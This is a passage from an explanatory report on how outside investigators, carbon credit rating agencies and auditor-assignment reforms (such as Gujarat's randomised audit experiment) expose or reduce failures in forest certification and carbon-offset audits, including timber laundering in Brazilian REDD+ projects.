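The group preferred not to "name and shame" auditors in public reporting unless they had committed fraud. Its members included Verra, Gold Standard, several auditing firms and the auditors' trade association, all of which have an interest in how strict the rules become. Caution is reasonable because an unproven accusation could ruin a small firm, but buyers need the names of persistently poor auditors to avoid the projects those firms approve. The group also discussed having programs pay auditors directly but did not recommend it. Its recommendations express the participants' views and do not bind the ICVCM.

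## How journalists, campaigners and satellites find what audits miss

Accreditation bodies judge auditors by their procedures and a few files. Journalists, campaigners and consumer groups usually start with the wood, the forest or the record of a suspicious sale. They exposed many of the failures described earlier, often with evidence that auditors could have collected but were not required to collect.

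### Testing the product

Auditors of paper companies compare what a company bought with what it sold, but they don't normally test what the paper is made of. In November 2023 the British consumer group Which? tested toilet paper from the five bamboo brands it considered the main ones on the market, all of which claimed to use only bamboo. An independent laboratory separated and identified the fibres using a standard industry test, TAPPI T 401. Which? published the results in 2024.

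Samples from Who Gives A Crap and The Cheeky Panda were entirely bamboo. Bazoo's was 26% bamboo. Naked Sprout's contained only 4% grass fibre and Bumboo's only 2.7%, and the laboratory could not identify the type of grass more closely. The rest of these three samples was mostly eucalyptus. Bazoo's and Bumboo's also contained acacia, which can come from deforested land in places such as Indonesia.

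All three brands had pointed to FSC certification. Bazoo said its manufacturer was certified and audited every six months. Bumboo found a problem in its supply chain and began testing every batch. Naked Sprout disputed the test method, but TAPPI, the industry association behind the method, saw nothing wrong with how Which? had applied it. The same test had found pure bamboo in two other brands, so the results can't be explained by the test routinely mistaking bamboo for wood.

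The test doesn't show where in the supply chain wood replaced the bamboo. The factory or its pulp supplier could have made the switch, and an auditor who saw consistent invoices would have had little reason to suspect either.

Fibre tests identify the type of plant but not where it grew. To check its origin, laboratories can measure stable isotopes, which are heavier and lighter forms of elements such as oxygen. Their ratios in wood vary with local rainfall and soil, so a laboratory can compare a table leg with reference samples from known forests. World Forest ID used similar chemical tests when it found that nearly half of its certified samples had false claims of origin.

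### Trade records and insiders

Customs records can expose illegal wood that looks legal to an auditor checking a single exporter's books. Suppose a country licenses loggers to fell 100,000 cubic metres of a species in a year, and customs offices abroad record imports of 150,000 cubic metres of that species from that country. Unless exporters were selling old stock, at least a third of the imported wood was felled without a licence.

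Records seldom show what a company knew. Schweighofer's managers offered bonuses for illegal wood to an investigator posing as a supplier, an offer they were unlikely to make to an auditor. Whistleblowers can tell investigators where to look. One led Verra to the Chinese rice projects, and another prompted an investigation of timber laundering in Brazil.

### Timber laundering in Brazilian carbon projects

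Timber in Brazil needs a Forest Origin Document (DOF) to be transported legally. Once the authorities approve a logging plan, the landowner can issue DOFs for the volume it allows. An owner who fells less than that can sell the spare documents to someone who has logged illegally elsewhere, such as on Indigenous land. In Mongabay's *Top brands buy Amazon carbon credits from suspected timber laundering scam* (2024), the federal police officer Alexandre Saraiva recalls a tapped phone call in which a logging company's owner said he had plenty of free wood and just needed a DOF.

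An anonymous source told Mongabay that people with convictions for timber laundering had taken part in two REDD+ projects in Amazonas state, Unitor and Fortaleza Ituxi. Ricardo Stoppe Júnior, a doctor reputed to be Brazil's largest individual seller of carbon credits, led both. The projects allowed some logging, partly because workers in the forest were expected to deter invaders. Mongabay asked the Center for Climate Crime Analysis (CCCA), a Dutch nonprofit, to check how much logging had really taken place.

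CCCA used satellite images processed to highlight the scars that loggers leave in the canopy. It then calculated

estimated harvest = logged area × average volume of timber per hectare

The average came from the landowner's own survey of the trees. CCCA compared the estimate with the volume declared in the DOF system.

The largest gap between declared and estimated harvests was at Fortaleza Ituxi. Loggers had worked only 35% of the area covered by one plan in 2018 and 2019, enough to yield about 48,600 cubic metres of timber, but the owners had declared 104,700, more than twice that. Across the two projects, CCCA found about 84,900 cubic metres of declared timber with no matching logging, enough to launder more than 4,200 truckloads of illegal timber. On one Unitor ranch, the estimated harvest was 11,900 cubic metres, but none was declared.

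Stoppe's company, Grupo Ituxi, denied any laundering and argued that only an inspection on the ground could establish how much wood loggers had removed. CCCA agreed that its volume figures were approximate. But inspectors from Brazil's environmental agency, Ibama, had already visited a sawmill in October 2021 that had declared 234 cubic metres of wood from Fortaleza Ituxi. The manager told them that no wood had moved, only paperwork. Ibama fined Stoppe's business 211,500 reais (about $39,000). Grupo Ituxi blamed a poor internet connection for a registration error and said that the sawmill had received the wood.

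Four firms from India, Colombia, Italy and Spain had audited the projects. In their reports, they raised only one problem with the logging, a mismatch between a table in Unitor's report and the developer's spreadsheet. The auditor, Rina, closed the matter in less than 20 days, once the developer had corrected the table. Unlike CCCA, which compared the developer's declarations with the forest, Rina had compared two of the developer's documents. Rina told Mongabay that Verra's standard did not require it to check criminal records or do an independent analysis.

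This kind of fraud doesn't necessarily inflate the number of credits, because some of the trees declared as felled are still standing. The damage is in the forest the laundered wood came from, so an auditor could measure the project's own carbon correctly and still miss the fraud.

### The police operation and its outcome

On 5 June 2024, about a week after Mongabay published the analysis, the federal police raided Stoppe's group in Operation Greenwashing. They arrested Stoppe and accused him of leading a vast illegal logging scheme, according to Reuters' *Illegal loggers profit from Brazil’s carbon credit projects* (2025). The police suspected the group of extracting 38,000 truckloads of illegal wood, some of which reached Europe and the United States (Mongabay, *Illegal timber from Amazon carbon credit projects reached Europe, U.S*, 2024). Verra put Unitor, Fortaleza Ituxi and a third Stoppe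 project, Evergreen, on hold and began a review.

The police concluded that the owners of the two projects had earned carbon credits while using the land to launder timber. They indicted 31 people for fraud and land-grabbing, according to Mongabay's *Brazil charges 31 people in major carbon credit fraud investigation* (2025). In Brazil, a police indictment is a formal accusation, and prosecutors decide whether it leads to criminal charges.

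In March 2026 federal prosecutors brought a civil case over Fortaleza Ituxi against Stoppe's company and Verra, as well as the project's technical consultant and a mapping firm. They asked the court to void all of the project's credits, arguing that nobody had properly consulted the traditional and Indigenous communities nearby. Their complaint (MPF, 2026) also seeks 96,000 reais in damages, less than 0.4% of the 26.5 million reais that the credits had earned. By May 2024 the project had sold about 1,193,000 of its 1,197,417 credits, so a ruling would come too late for nearly all the buyers. Lang reports in *Ricardo Stoppe Júnior* that prosecutors also want the credits from Unitor and Evergreen cancelled.

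### Watching forests from above

Alert systems compare each new satellite image of a forest with earlier ones and flag sudden loss of canopy, often within days or weeks. A forest auditor typically returns once a year, and a carbon project can go years between verifications. Many deforestation maps use 30-metre pixels, so a one-hectare clearing covers about 11 of them. But a logger who takes a few trees from each hectare may not change any pixel enough to set off an alert, so CCCA needed a method designed to detect logging scars.

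Researchers can also estimate how much carbon a forest holds. Lasers on aircraft or satellites measure canopy height, which researchers convert into carbon using ground measurements of trees. Suppose a developer claims that each hectare would release 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide if cleared, but the true figure is 300. A project that saves 100 hectares then gets 40,000 credits instead of 30,000, even if its deforestation baseline is accurate.

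Sylvera, a firm that rates carbon credits, estimated in 2021 that the Kariba project in Zimbabwe had overstated its carbon stock by roughly 33% and future deforestation by 75% to 90%. Verra later concluded that 15.2 million of Kariba's credits, or 55%, were excess, according to Sylvera's *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (2025). Remote sensing can measure the carbon stock fairly directly, but researchers still need a comparison, such as a synthetic control, to test the deforestation forecast.

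### Why clients have less influence

Outside investigators don't depend on fees from the companies they investigate. Subscribers fund Which?, donors fund most campaign groups and taxpayers fund the police. Even if a company refuses to answer questions, investigators can still gather evidence by buying products such as toilet paper, as Which? did, or by using satellite images.

Outsiders can also change how auditors behave by making bad approvals more likely to be exposed. But that works only if exposure hurts the auditor as well as the project. The prosecutors in the Fortaleza Ituxi case sued the developer, its consultants and Verra, but none of the auditors.

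### What outsiders miss

Investigators usually choose cases because something already looks wrong. CCCA examined two projects after a tip, so its findings can't show how many other REDD+ projects are used to launder timber. Which? had a better basis for comparison because it tested what it believed were the five main brands, rather than the most suspicious ones. But its samples can't show how much of each brand's total output was wood.

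Discovery also tends to come late. The logging with the largest discrepancy at Fortaleza Ituxi took place in 2018 and 2019, and Mongabay published the analysis in 2024. By then companies had retired 2.3 million credits from Unitor. Some evidence was available earlier, since Ibama had fined Stoppe's business in 2021 and suspended four logging authorisations on Unitor ranches in 2023. Brazil's environment ministry told Reuters that people "can and should" use Ibama's public database of violations to check conservation projects that sell credits, which an auditor could have done without a satellite or an informant.

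Satellite images also can't show whether logging was legal. Licensed and illegal harvests look similar from above, and CCCA's images became evidence of laundering only when CCCA compared them with the declared volumes. Proving that someone intended to deceive usually takes documents or witnesses.

Journalists and campaigners also have reasons to exaggerate. A scandal attracts more readers and donors than a report that everything was in order, and organisations like to take credit for results. Mongabay's *How investigative reporting led to a crackdown on illegal carbon credit schemes* presents the police raid as a result of its reporting. The reporting may have helped, but the police probably needed more than a week or two to prepare such a large operation. Mongabay's original article also describes official investigations of the same properties that began years earlier.

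The risk of lawsuits discourages campaigners from publishing what they find. Drugmand (2026), in *Greenpeace’s Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*, reports that Greenpeace faces a $345 million verdict in the United States, where the pipeline company Energy Transfer sued it over the Dakota Access Pipeline protests. A North Dakota court refused a new trial, and Greenpeace (2026) says it plans to appeal. The case did not concern an investigation of timber or carbon credits, but a judgment of that size could bankrupt a small group, and even the threat of a suit might deter one from naming a company.

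### Standard-setters adopt the same tools

FSC's transaction verification applies the idea of matching records to its own certificate holders. ASI, which also accredits FSC's auditors, carries out these checks.

In the birch plywood trade, sellers had hidden their sales completely. The Turkish company Petek told its auditor that it had sold no FSC products from 2021 to 2023, but three customers reported buying FSC plywood from it (FSC, *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation*, 2025). ASI also made 12 assessment visits, some unannounced. FSC blocked Petek and three other companies in October 2025, then four more in May 2026.

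| Supply chain | Certificate holders checked | Period of sales | Results published | Companies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo | 425 | July–December 2021 | September 2024 | 5 |
| Afrormosia (African teak) | 172 | 2022 | January 2025 | 0 |
| Birch plywood | 78 | July 2022–June 2023 | October 2025, July 2026 | 8 |
| Eurasian birch panels | 665 | 2023 | 2026 | None named yet |

These figures don't measure how common fraud is across FSC, because FSC chooses supply chains partly for their risk and blocks companies only when it has enough evidence against them. But the figures include a result that a journalist would be unlikely to publish, reported in FSC's *No false claims detected in African teak supply chains* (2025). ASI found volume mismatches in the afrormosia trade and resolved all of them.

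Results from these checks arrive at least two years after the sales, and the checks depend on companies handing over their records. Some birch traders gave up their certificates after the investigation began, possibly to avoid sharing records, which left gaps in the evidence needed to check other companies' trades (FSC's *Results of the Eurasia birch wood panel investigation*). FSC's *Integrity Risks Identified in Bamboo Supply Chains* (2024) describes a bamboo company that repeatedly obtained a certificate and dropped it within 12 months, so it never reached its first surveillance audit. The report also describes a company that lost its certificate and reappeared under a new name.

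FSC has since closed some of these gaps. Companies could previously avoid an annual audit by reporting no FSC sales, which gave them a reason to hide sales. FSC now requires the audit regardless of sales for companies in mainland China that handle bamboo, solid wood, veneer or wood panels. It also publishes the names of certificate holders that report no FSC sales (FSC (2026)). A buyer with an FSC invoice from a company on that list can see that either the invoice or the company's report to the auditor is probably false.

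FSC also uses wood identification tests in its investigations of the Eurasian birch trade. In June 2025, more than a year after Which? found wood in the bamboo toilet paper, FSC began its first transaction verification of paper products, covering takeaway food containers in 28 countries (PAPNEWS's *New investigation into certified takeaway food container supply chains*).

Verra plans to track deforestation at Kariba periodically with its own Long-Term Monitoring System, even though the project has left its carbon program. If the forest loses more carbon than Kariba's contributions to the shared buffer can cover, Verra will cancel additional buffer credits. It can do this without the developer commissioning an audit.

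## Carbon credit rating agencies paid by buyers

Unlike journalists and campaigners, rating agencies routinely assess hundreds of carbon projects, and they sell their opinions mainly to credit buyers and traders. Their ratings are a partial test of what happens when the developer isn't the customer.

### What the agencies sell

BeZero Carbon, Sylvera and Calyx Global are private companies that sell subscriptions. Their main customers are credit traders, online marketplaces and corporate sustainability departments, according to *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego, 2023), a study funded by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. MSCI, a much larger firm best known for its stock indexes, sells carbon ratings alongside its other investment research. Its rating system builds on one that Trove Research began developing in 2021, according to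 MSCI's *Carbon Project Ratings*.

The table combines counts from Wawrzynowicz and colleagues with later ones from Calyx Global's *Which companies are buying the highest-quality carbon credits?* (2026) and MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon-Credit Market* (2025).

| Agency | Grades | Projects rated |
|---|---|---|
| BeZero | AAA to D | More than 315 (June 2023) |
| Sylvera | AAA to D | More than 150 (June 2023) |
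| Calyx Global | A+ to E | More than 1,000 (May 2026) |
| MSCI | AAA to CCC | More than 4,400, plus nearly 250 in the pipeline (September 2025) |

Unlike a VVB, a rating agency judges how likely each credit is to represent a real tonne, so it can give a low rating to a project that correctly followed a bad methodology. This is an important advantage because much of the over-crediting came from the rules. But an agency can't stop a program from issuing credits and can only influence what buyers will pay for them. At the registry Isometric, by contrast, buyers fund the verifiers' work before any credits exist.

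### How a project gets its grade

Keo Seima Wildlife Sanctuary is a REDD+ project in Cambodia. Under the agencies' published frameworks, analysts assess its additionality and compare the developer's baseline with their own estimate of deforestation. That estimate is based partly on satellite data on similar forest over the same years. They then consider leakage and permanence, which depends on the risk that fire or clearing later releases the stored carbon. Calyx and Sylvera judge permanence over 100 years. Calyx and BeZero also examine whether the program's buffer of spare credits could cover such losses.

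Averaging these scores would be misleading. A project with full marks for its baseline, leakage and permanence but zero for additionality would average 75 out of 100, even though none of its credits represented a real reduction. The agencies therefore use the additionality score to limit the final grade, as Wawrzynowicz and colleagues explain. Calyx never lets the grade exceed that score. When a project gets the lowest additionality score, Sylvera gives it the lowest grade, or the second lowest in at most 10% of cases. BeZero allows such a project to reach BB, the fifth-highest of its eight grades, although most get a B or C.

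In June 2023 the Keo Seima project had an A from BeZero and an E, the lowest grade, from Calyx. BeZero cannot have given it the lowest additionality score, because that would have capped its rating at BB. Calyx could have given the E because of additionality alone, whatever it thought of the baseline. Calyx did not publish its reasoning, so only its customers could find out whether it had.

The agencies also disagree about whether benefits to wildlife and local people belong in the grade. Sylvera and Calyx score them separately, while MSCI includes them in its main rating, according to Forliance's *Carbon Credit Ratings*.

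### How often agencies agree

Wawrzynowicz and colleagues compared the ratings of six forest projects on 2 June 2023. The agencies differed most on these three:

| Project | BeZero (AAA to D) | Calyx (A to E) | Sylvera (Tier 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, Brazil | C | D | Tier 1 |
| Keo Seima, Cambodia | A | E | Tier 1, under review |
| Mai Ndombe, Democratic Republic of Congo | B | E | Tier 2, under review |

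The Calyx and Sylvera grades come from a marketplace that used simplified versions of the two agencies' scales. Ratings of the Envira project resembled those of Mai Ndombe, and all the agencies gave low ratings to the other two projects, Luangwa and Guanaré.

Six projects are too few to show how often the agencies agree, and they have rated many more since. But their disagreements over Ecomapua and Keo Seima are too large to be explained by small differences in grading. A buyer who subscribed only to Sylvera would have thought Ecomapua's credits were among the best available, while BeZero and Calyx customers would have avoided them.

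Some of the confusion comes from the agencies' different scales. A grade of B is the fourth-highest of Calyx's ten full grades but the sixth-highest of eight at BeZero and Sylvera. The agencies also group risks differently before scoring them. For example, Calyx scores additionality and over-crediting separately (Calyx Global, 2026).

Skreta and Veldkamp's argument about shopping for ratings applies here even though buyers pay for the ratings. A broker selling Ecomapua credits could quote Sylvera's rating and leave out the other two.

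### Whether low grades come before official findings

The best-documented early warning concerns Kariba, where Sylvera's 2021 estimates came well before Verra's own finding of over-crediting. The trade article *Carbon Credit Rating Firms Seek to Boost Buyers Confidence* claims more broadly that agencies warned of weak projects long before the media did. It cites Sylvera's finding that fewer than a third of REDD+ projects were high quality.

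Given that statistic, a few successful warnings also prove little. An agency that withholds its top grades from two-thirds of REDD+ projects would, even if it graded at random, have withheld them from about two-thirds of the projects that later became scandals. To demonstrate skill, it would need to show that crediting programs later found over-crediting more often in its low-rated projects than in its high-rated ones.

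### Whether better grades raise prices

Higher-rated credits sell for more on average. According to MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025*, the average price of credits rated BBB or above rose from $5.60 in 2024 to $6.80 in 2025. The gap between these and lower-rated credits widened from $2.90 to $5.10, so the price of lower-rated credits fell from about $2.70 to $1.70. By the end of 2025, the premium was around 360%.

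BeZero Carbon calculated that by 2025 each step up its rating scale added 40% to a credit's price, compared with about 30% in its earlier study, *Towards efficiency*. At 40% a step, an A-rated credit would cost about 2.7 times as much as a B-rated one, which is three steps lower. In October 2026 BusinessGreen's *BeZero Carbon* (2026) reported that a new BeZero study had found a link between ratings and prices in most active markets. Sylvera's data show a similar pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, credits it rated BBB or higher made up 27% of the rated credits that companies retired but 51% of their value, so on average they cost about 2.8 times as much as the rest.

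All three firms sell ratings, so they benefit if people believe ratings affect prices. But *Carbon Offsets* (Kim, Li and Wu, 2026) compared BeZero's grades with prices from a separate data company and also found that low-rated credits were much cheaper. Credits for reductions made in 2020 averaged $15 if rated AA and $8 if rated BBB.

A study of more than 7,200 sales by one large broker from 2018 to 2024 provides contrary evidence. MIT Sloan's *Carbon credit prices driven more by buyer identity than climate impact* (2026) reports that the buyer's identity explained 62% of the variation in price. Forest protection and cookstove credits, which independent assessors rated poorly, cost two to more than four times as much as credits from more reliable project types, such as waste management.

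These findings can both be true. A buyer may prefer forests to landfills because they make a better story, and still pay more for a well-rated forest project than for a badly rated one. The broker's data also end in 2024, before the premium in MSCI's indexes widened. MSCI (2024) itself found that the link between quality and price was inconsistent for individual projects.

It is also unclear how much of the premium the ratings cause. A tree-planting project may sell expensive credits because planting trees costs more than running an old wind farm, and get a better grade for unrelated reasons. *What carbon credit retirements tell us about buyer behaviour* (Ramesh and Nobre Dias, 2025) found that companies retired a project's credits nearly twice as fast after BeZero rated the project. But BeZero may choose to rate projects that buyers are already interested in.

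### When an honest baseline pays

The size of the premium matters because an inflated baseline gives the developer more credits to sell. In the earlier rainforest example, the developer received 320,000 credits a year using one reference region and 80,000 using the other. Suppose the larger number leads to a rating below BBB and the smaller number to a higher rating, and the credits sell at MSCI's average prices in both cases.

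| Year | 320,000 lower-rated credits | 80,000 higher-rated credits |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $864,000 | $448,000 |
| 2025 | $544,000 | $544,000 |

At 2024 prices, the inflated baseline earned almost twice as much as the honest one. At 2025 prices, they earned the same, because the honest baseline produced a quarter as many credits but each sold for four times as much. In general, an honest baseline earns more only if the ratio between the prices is larger than the factor of over-crediting. Swinfield and colleagues put that factor at 10.7 for REDD+ overall, so even a 360% premium, which makes the price 4.6 times as high, would not have been enough for the worst projects.

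### What buyers want

When buyers pay for ratings, developers have no financial influence over the rater, but this helps only if buyers want good credits. Kim and colleagues found that BeZero had rated only 17% of the projects from which publicly listed companies retired credits, and that 70% of the credits these companies retired cost less than $4. Companies without a board committee or similar oversight of climate policy used more offsets and were less likely to choose rated ones.

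Companies also benefited from buying cheap credits. Some had dropped in a widely used ranking of environmental and social performance after the firm behind it changed its method. Those that then bought low-quality offsets recovered in the ranking and regained institutional investors, much as companies that cut their own emissions did. A company that wants this result has no reason to pay for a rating that might show its offsets are low quality.

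Pedraza, Williams and Zeni (2026), in *Where Firms Retire Carbon Offsets*, found a similar problem with local reputation. When a company opened a subsidiary in a country, it began retiring many more credits from that country, but from lower-quality projects than it used elsewhere. Where companies with local operations dominated demand, prices tracked quality less closely.

Other buyers use ratings to refuse bad credits. Market participants told S&P Global that a high rating had become a prerequisite for some deals (*Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing*, 2025). Ratings can protect these buyers, but others can still buy the credits they reject.

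### Business with developers and programs

In 2023 Wawrzynowicz and colleagues reviewed public information and found no evident conflict of interest at any of the agencies they studied. BeZero said it neither sold credits nor advised developers. Sylvera said it took no payments from developers, auditors or registries.

BeZero has since begun rating projects before they issue credits, starting with a forest management scheme in Malaysia, as Keating reports in *BeZero Carbon launches 'world first' rating system for 'ex-ante' carbon credits*. Such ratings help investors avoid funding bad projects. They also help developers raise money, so an agency that let developers pay for them would bring back the client-pays model.

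Sylvera now markets data directly to developers and promotes a toolkit that helps them choose sites, estimate baselines and monitor forests (Sylvera, 2026). In May 2026 Verra named Sylvera, Kanop and Chloris Geospatial as vetted data providers for VM0047, its methodology for planting and restoring forests. Developers will also be able to get Sylvera's data through Verra's project platform.

Under VM0047, the data help determine how many credits a project receives, because the methodology compares tree growth inside the project with growth on similar land outside. If a project's trees absorb 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and those on the comparison land absorb 4, the project has added 6 tonnes per hectare. If the data miss half the growth on the comparison land, the project appears to have added 8 tonnes per hectare, a third more than it actually did.

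Sylvera also rates reforestation projects. If it used the same data for the rating, it would probably repeat the mistake, even if its analysts were impartial. A low rating could also cost it a developer's data business, which creates a weaker version of the VVB's conflict of interest. However, Verra checked that Sylvera's approach met the methodology's requirements, and it tells developers on its *VM0047 Afforestation, Reforestation, and Revegetation, v1.1* page that they can use any provider.

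### Why bond raters stopped charging investors

Bond rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors too. In the 1970s they began charging the companies that issue the bonds. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

If rating a project costs $100,000, 50 buyers can cover it by paying $2,000 each. But if 40 of them can get the rating from a friend or a website, the other 10 would have to pay $10,000 each, and some of them would leave too. An issuer will pay the whole cost because a good rating lets it borrow more cheaply, but it also wants the rating to be high. Kim and colleagues cite research linking issuer-paid ratings to inflated ratings, and argue that selling carbon ratings to buyers reduces this risk.

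Carbon rating agencies face the same free-riding problem. BeZero publishes its grades for free and charges for the detailed analysis. In 2023 Sylvera and Calyx kept most of their grades for subscribers, which protected their income but made it harder for outsiders to check their work. Selling data to developers also brings in income that free-riding doesn't reduce, so buyer-paid agencies may continue to grow more dependent on money from the companies they rate.

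Carbon raters' errors are also less likely to be discovered than bond raters' errors. When a highly rated borrower defaults, investors lose money and can see that the rating was wrong. BeZero Carbon acknowledges in *Quality isn't binary in the voluntary carbon market* that carbon credits, unlike bonds, are not financially settled. A company that retires a highly rated but worthless credit may never learn that the rating was wrong.

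## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Rating agencies give buyers a second opinion, but the developer still chooses and pays its own auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator stopped factories from choosing their own auditors and measured the effect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best direct evidence that auditors report differently when their incentives change.

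### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

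Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit, from a central pool of money raised for the study. Engineering colleges then did back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the readings at the same spots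 in the factory, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the gaps for water and for air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment at 45,000.

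Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at factories in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
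| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors in the reformed system still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

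Some firms worked in both the old and reformed systems at once, which helps test whether the results arose because better auditors were keener to join the reformed one. In a comparison that adjusted for which firm did the audit, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the reformed system. When the researchers compared the same firms' reports directly with back-checks, the improvement was similar in size to the other estimates but not statistically significant.

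Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of policies, puts the reduction at 28%. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 0.5% of readings. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

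The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts. They were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The researchers tested more frequent government inspections in the same project. According to preliminary results in their companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), raising inspections from about two a year to four led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution.

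### Why no single change gets the credit

Each factory in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose and pay their auditors. Testing every combination of the changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 factories, and groups that small are too small to detect anything but very large effects.

The changes also depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could pocket the extra money. Back-checks would give weak incentives if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would attract clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

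Two comparisons give some evidence about the separate effects, though it is weaker than the main results because neither comparison was randomised. During the first year, reported pollution drifted down in the reformed group as factories cleaned up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, with no such jump in the old system. Duflo and colleagues also found that auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

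Reports were already more accurate in the first year, before the bonuses. But by then the auditors were also randomly assigned, paid by a new payer at nearly twice the usual fee, and subject to a one-in-five chance of a back-check. A carbon program that only started paying the auditor itself, in place of the developer, could not expect the same results.

### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court did not approve it until 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funds evaluations of development policies, helped pay for the experiment. The Board adopted random assignment and fixed fees, but by 2019 it had not hired outside experts to repeat measurements in the factories. Its own officials scrutinised the reports instead.

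Since March 2015 the Board's software has assigned the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. Factories once again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. In 2020 the Board still planned to assign auditors at random, according to an official notice summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

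India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined audit reports on 26 industrial units for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six of the reports gave the unit's total air emissions, and five of those totals were wrong, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 CAG report on air pollution. Some air readings did not match those from the Board's inspections or from continuous monitors. The Board had not raised the missing data with the auditors.

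These findings suggest that an auditor whom the factory didn't choose can still do poor work if nobody follows up on it. They don't show that the reform failed. CAG did not compare the reports with older ones or estimate how often auditors falsely reported compliance, and the Board had not told auditors to calculate total emissions for major polluters such as power plants and refineries.

By 2019 no other Indian state had copied the system. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied it and kept their existing rules, under which factories certified their own compliance. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random assignment of auditors. But factories can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, according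 to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the factory but leave fees to later guidelines. The government did not name the agency that will run the scheme until March 2026, according to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*.

### Mandatory rotation

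Rotation rules make a client change auditors after a set period. They address the gradual slide into leniency that Moore and colleagues described, because a new auditor has no past decisions to defend and may report problems the last one let through. Rotation also reduces what an auditor can lose by refusing a project. If the client brings in $40,000 of profit a year and two years remain after the current one, the auditor risks losing $80,000, an amount that falls to zero in the final year.

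Under mandatory rotation, the client still picks the next auditor and can move from one lenient firm to another. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Rotation also forces auditors to keep looking for new clients, which could make them more lenient. In the New York emissions tests, new stations that still had to win customers responded most strongly to competition.

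California lets the same firm verify an offset project for no more than six of any nine consecutive reporting periods. This limit could not have prevented the over-crediting in the state's forest program, because every new verifier had to apply the same regional averages.

The earlier experiment in company accounting suggests that some bias is present from the first audit, since the accountants favoured an imaginary client with which they had no history. Familiarity may add to this bias. Auditors of factories supplying Western brands found slightly fewer violations when someone on the team had been there before, which is an argument for rotating individual auditors as well as firms.

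Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation when Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt the rotation requirement.

### Random assignment

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors or those with the highest estimates, so honest errors would tend to cancel out across projects. An individual project could still receive too many or too few credits by chance.

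Assigning auditors at random removes most of their fear of losing a client, since the client doesn't choose the next auditor. A developer could still offer a bribe or other work, and an auditor might still sympathise with the people it meets on site. If all the auditors in the pool are lenient, random assignment won't make the audits stricter.

The Social & Labor Convergence Program (SLCP), which runs a shared assessment of working conditions in factories, lets a factory choose its verifier, but since April 2026 only from a preselected list. According to SLCP, the list leaves out the firm that did the factory's last verification and any firm under suspension, and it includes firms with a quality score below 4 only if a random draw selects them.

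This combines rotation with a limited choice. A factory can still pick the most lenient firm on its list, but a verifier now has a reason to protect its score as well as please its clients. How well this works depends on whether the scores penalise leniency. For example, an auditor who accepts inflated baselines can look good on Verra's scorecards.

### Paying through the program

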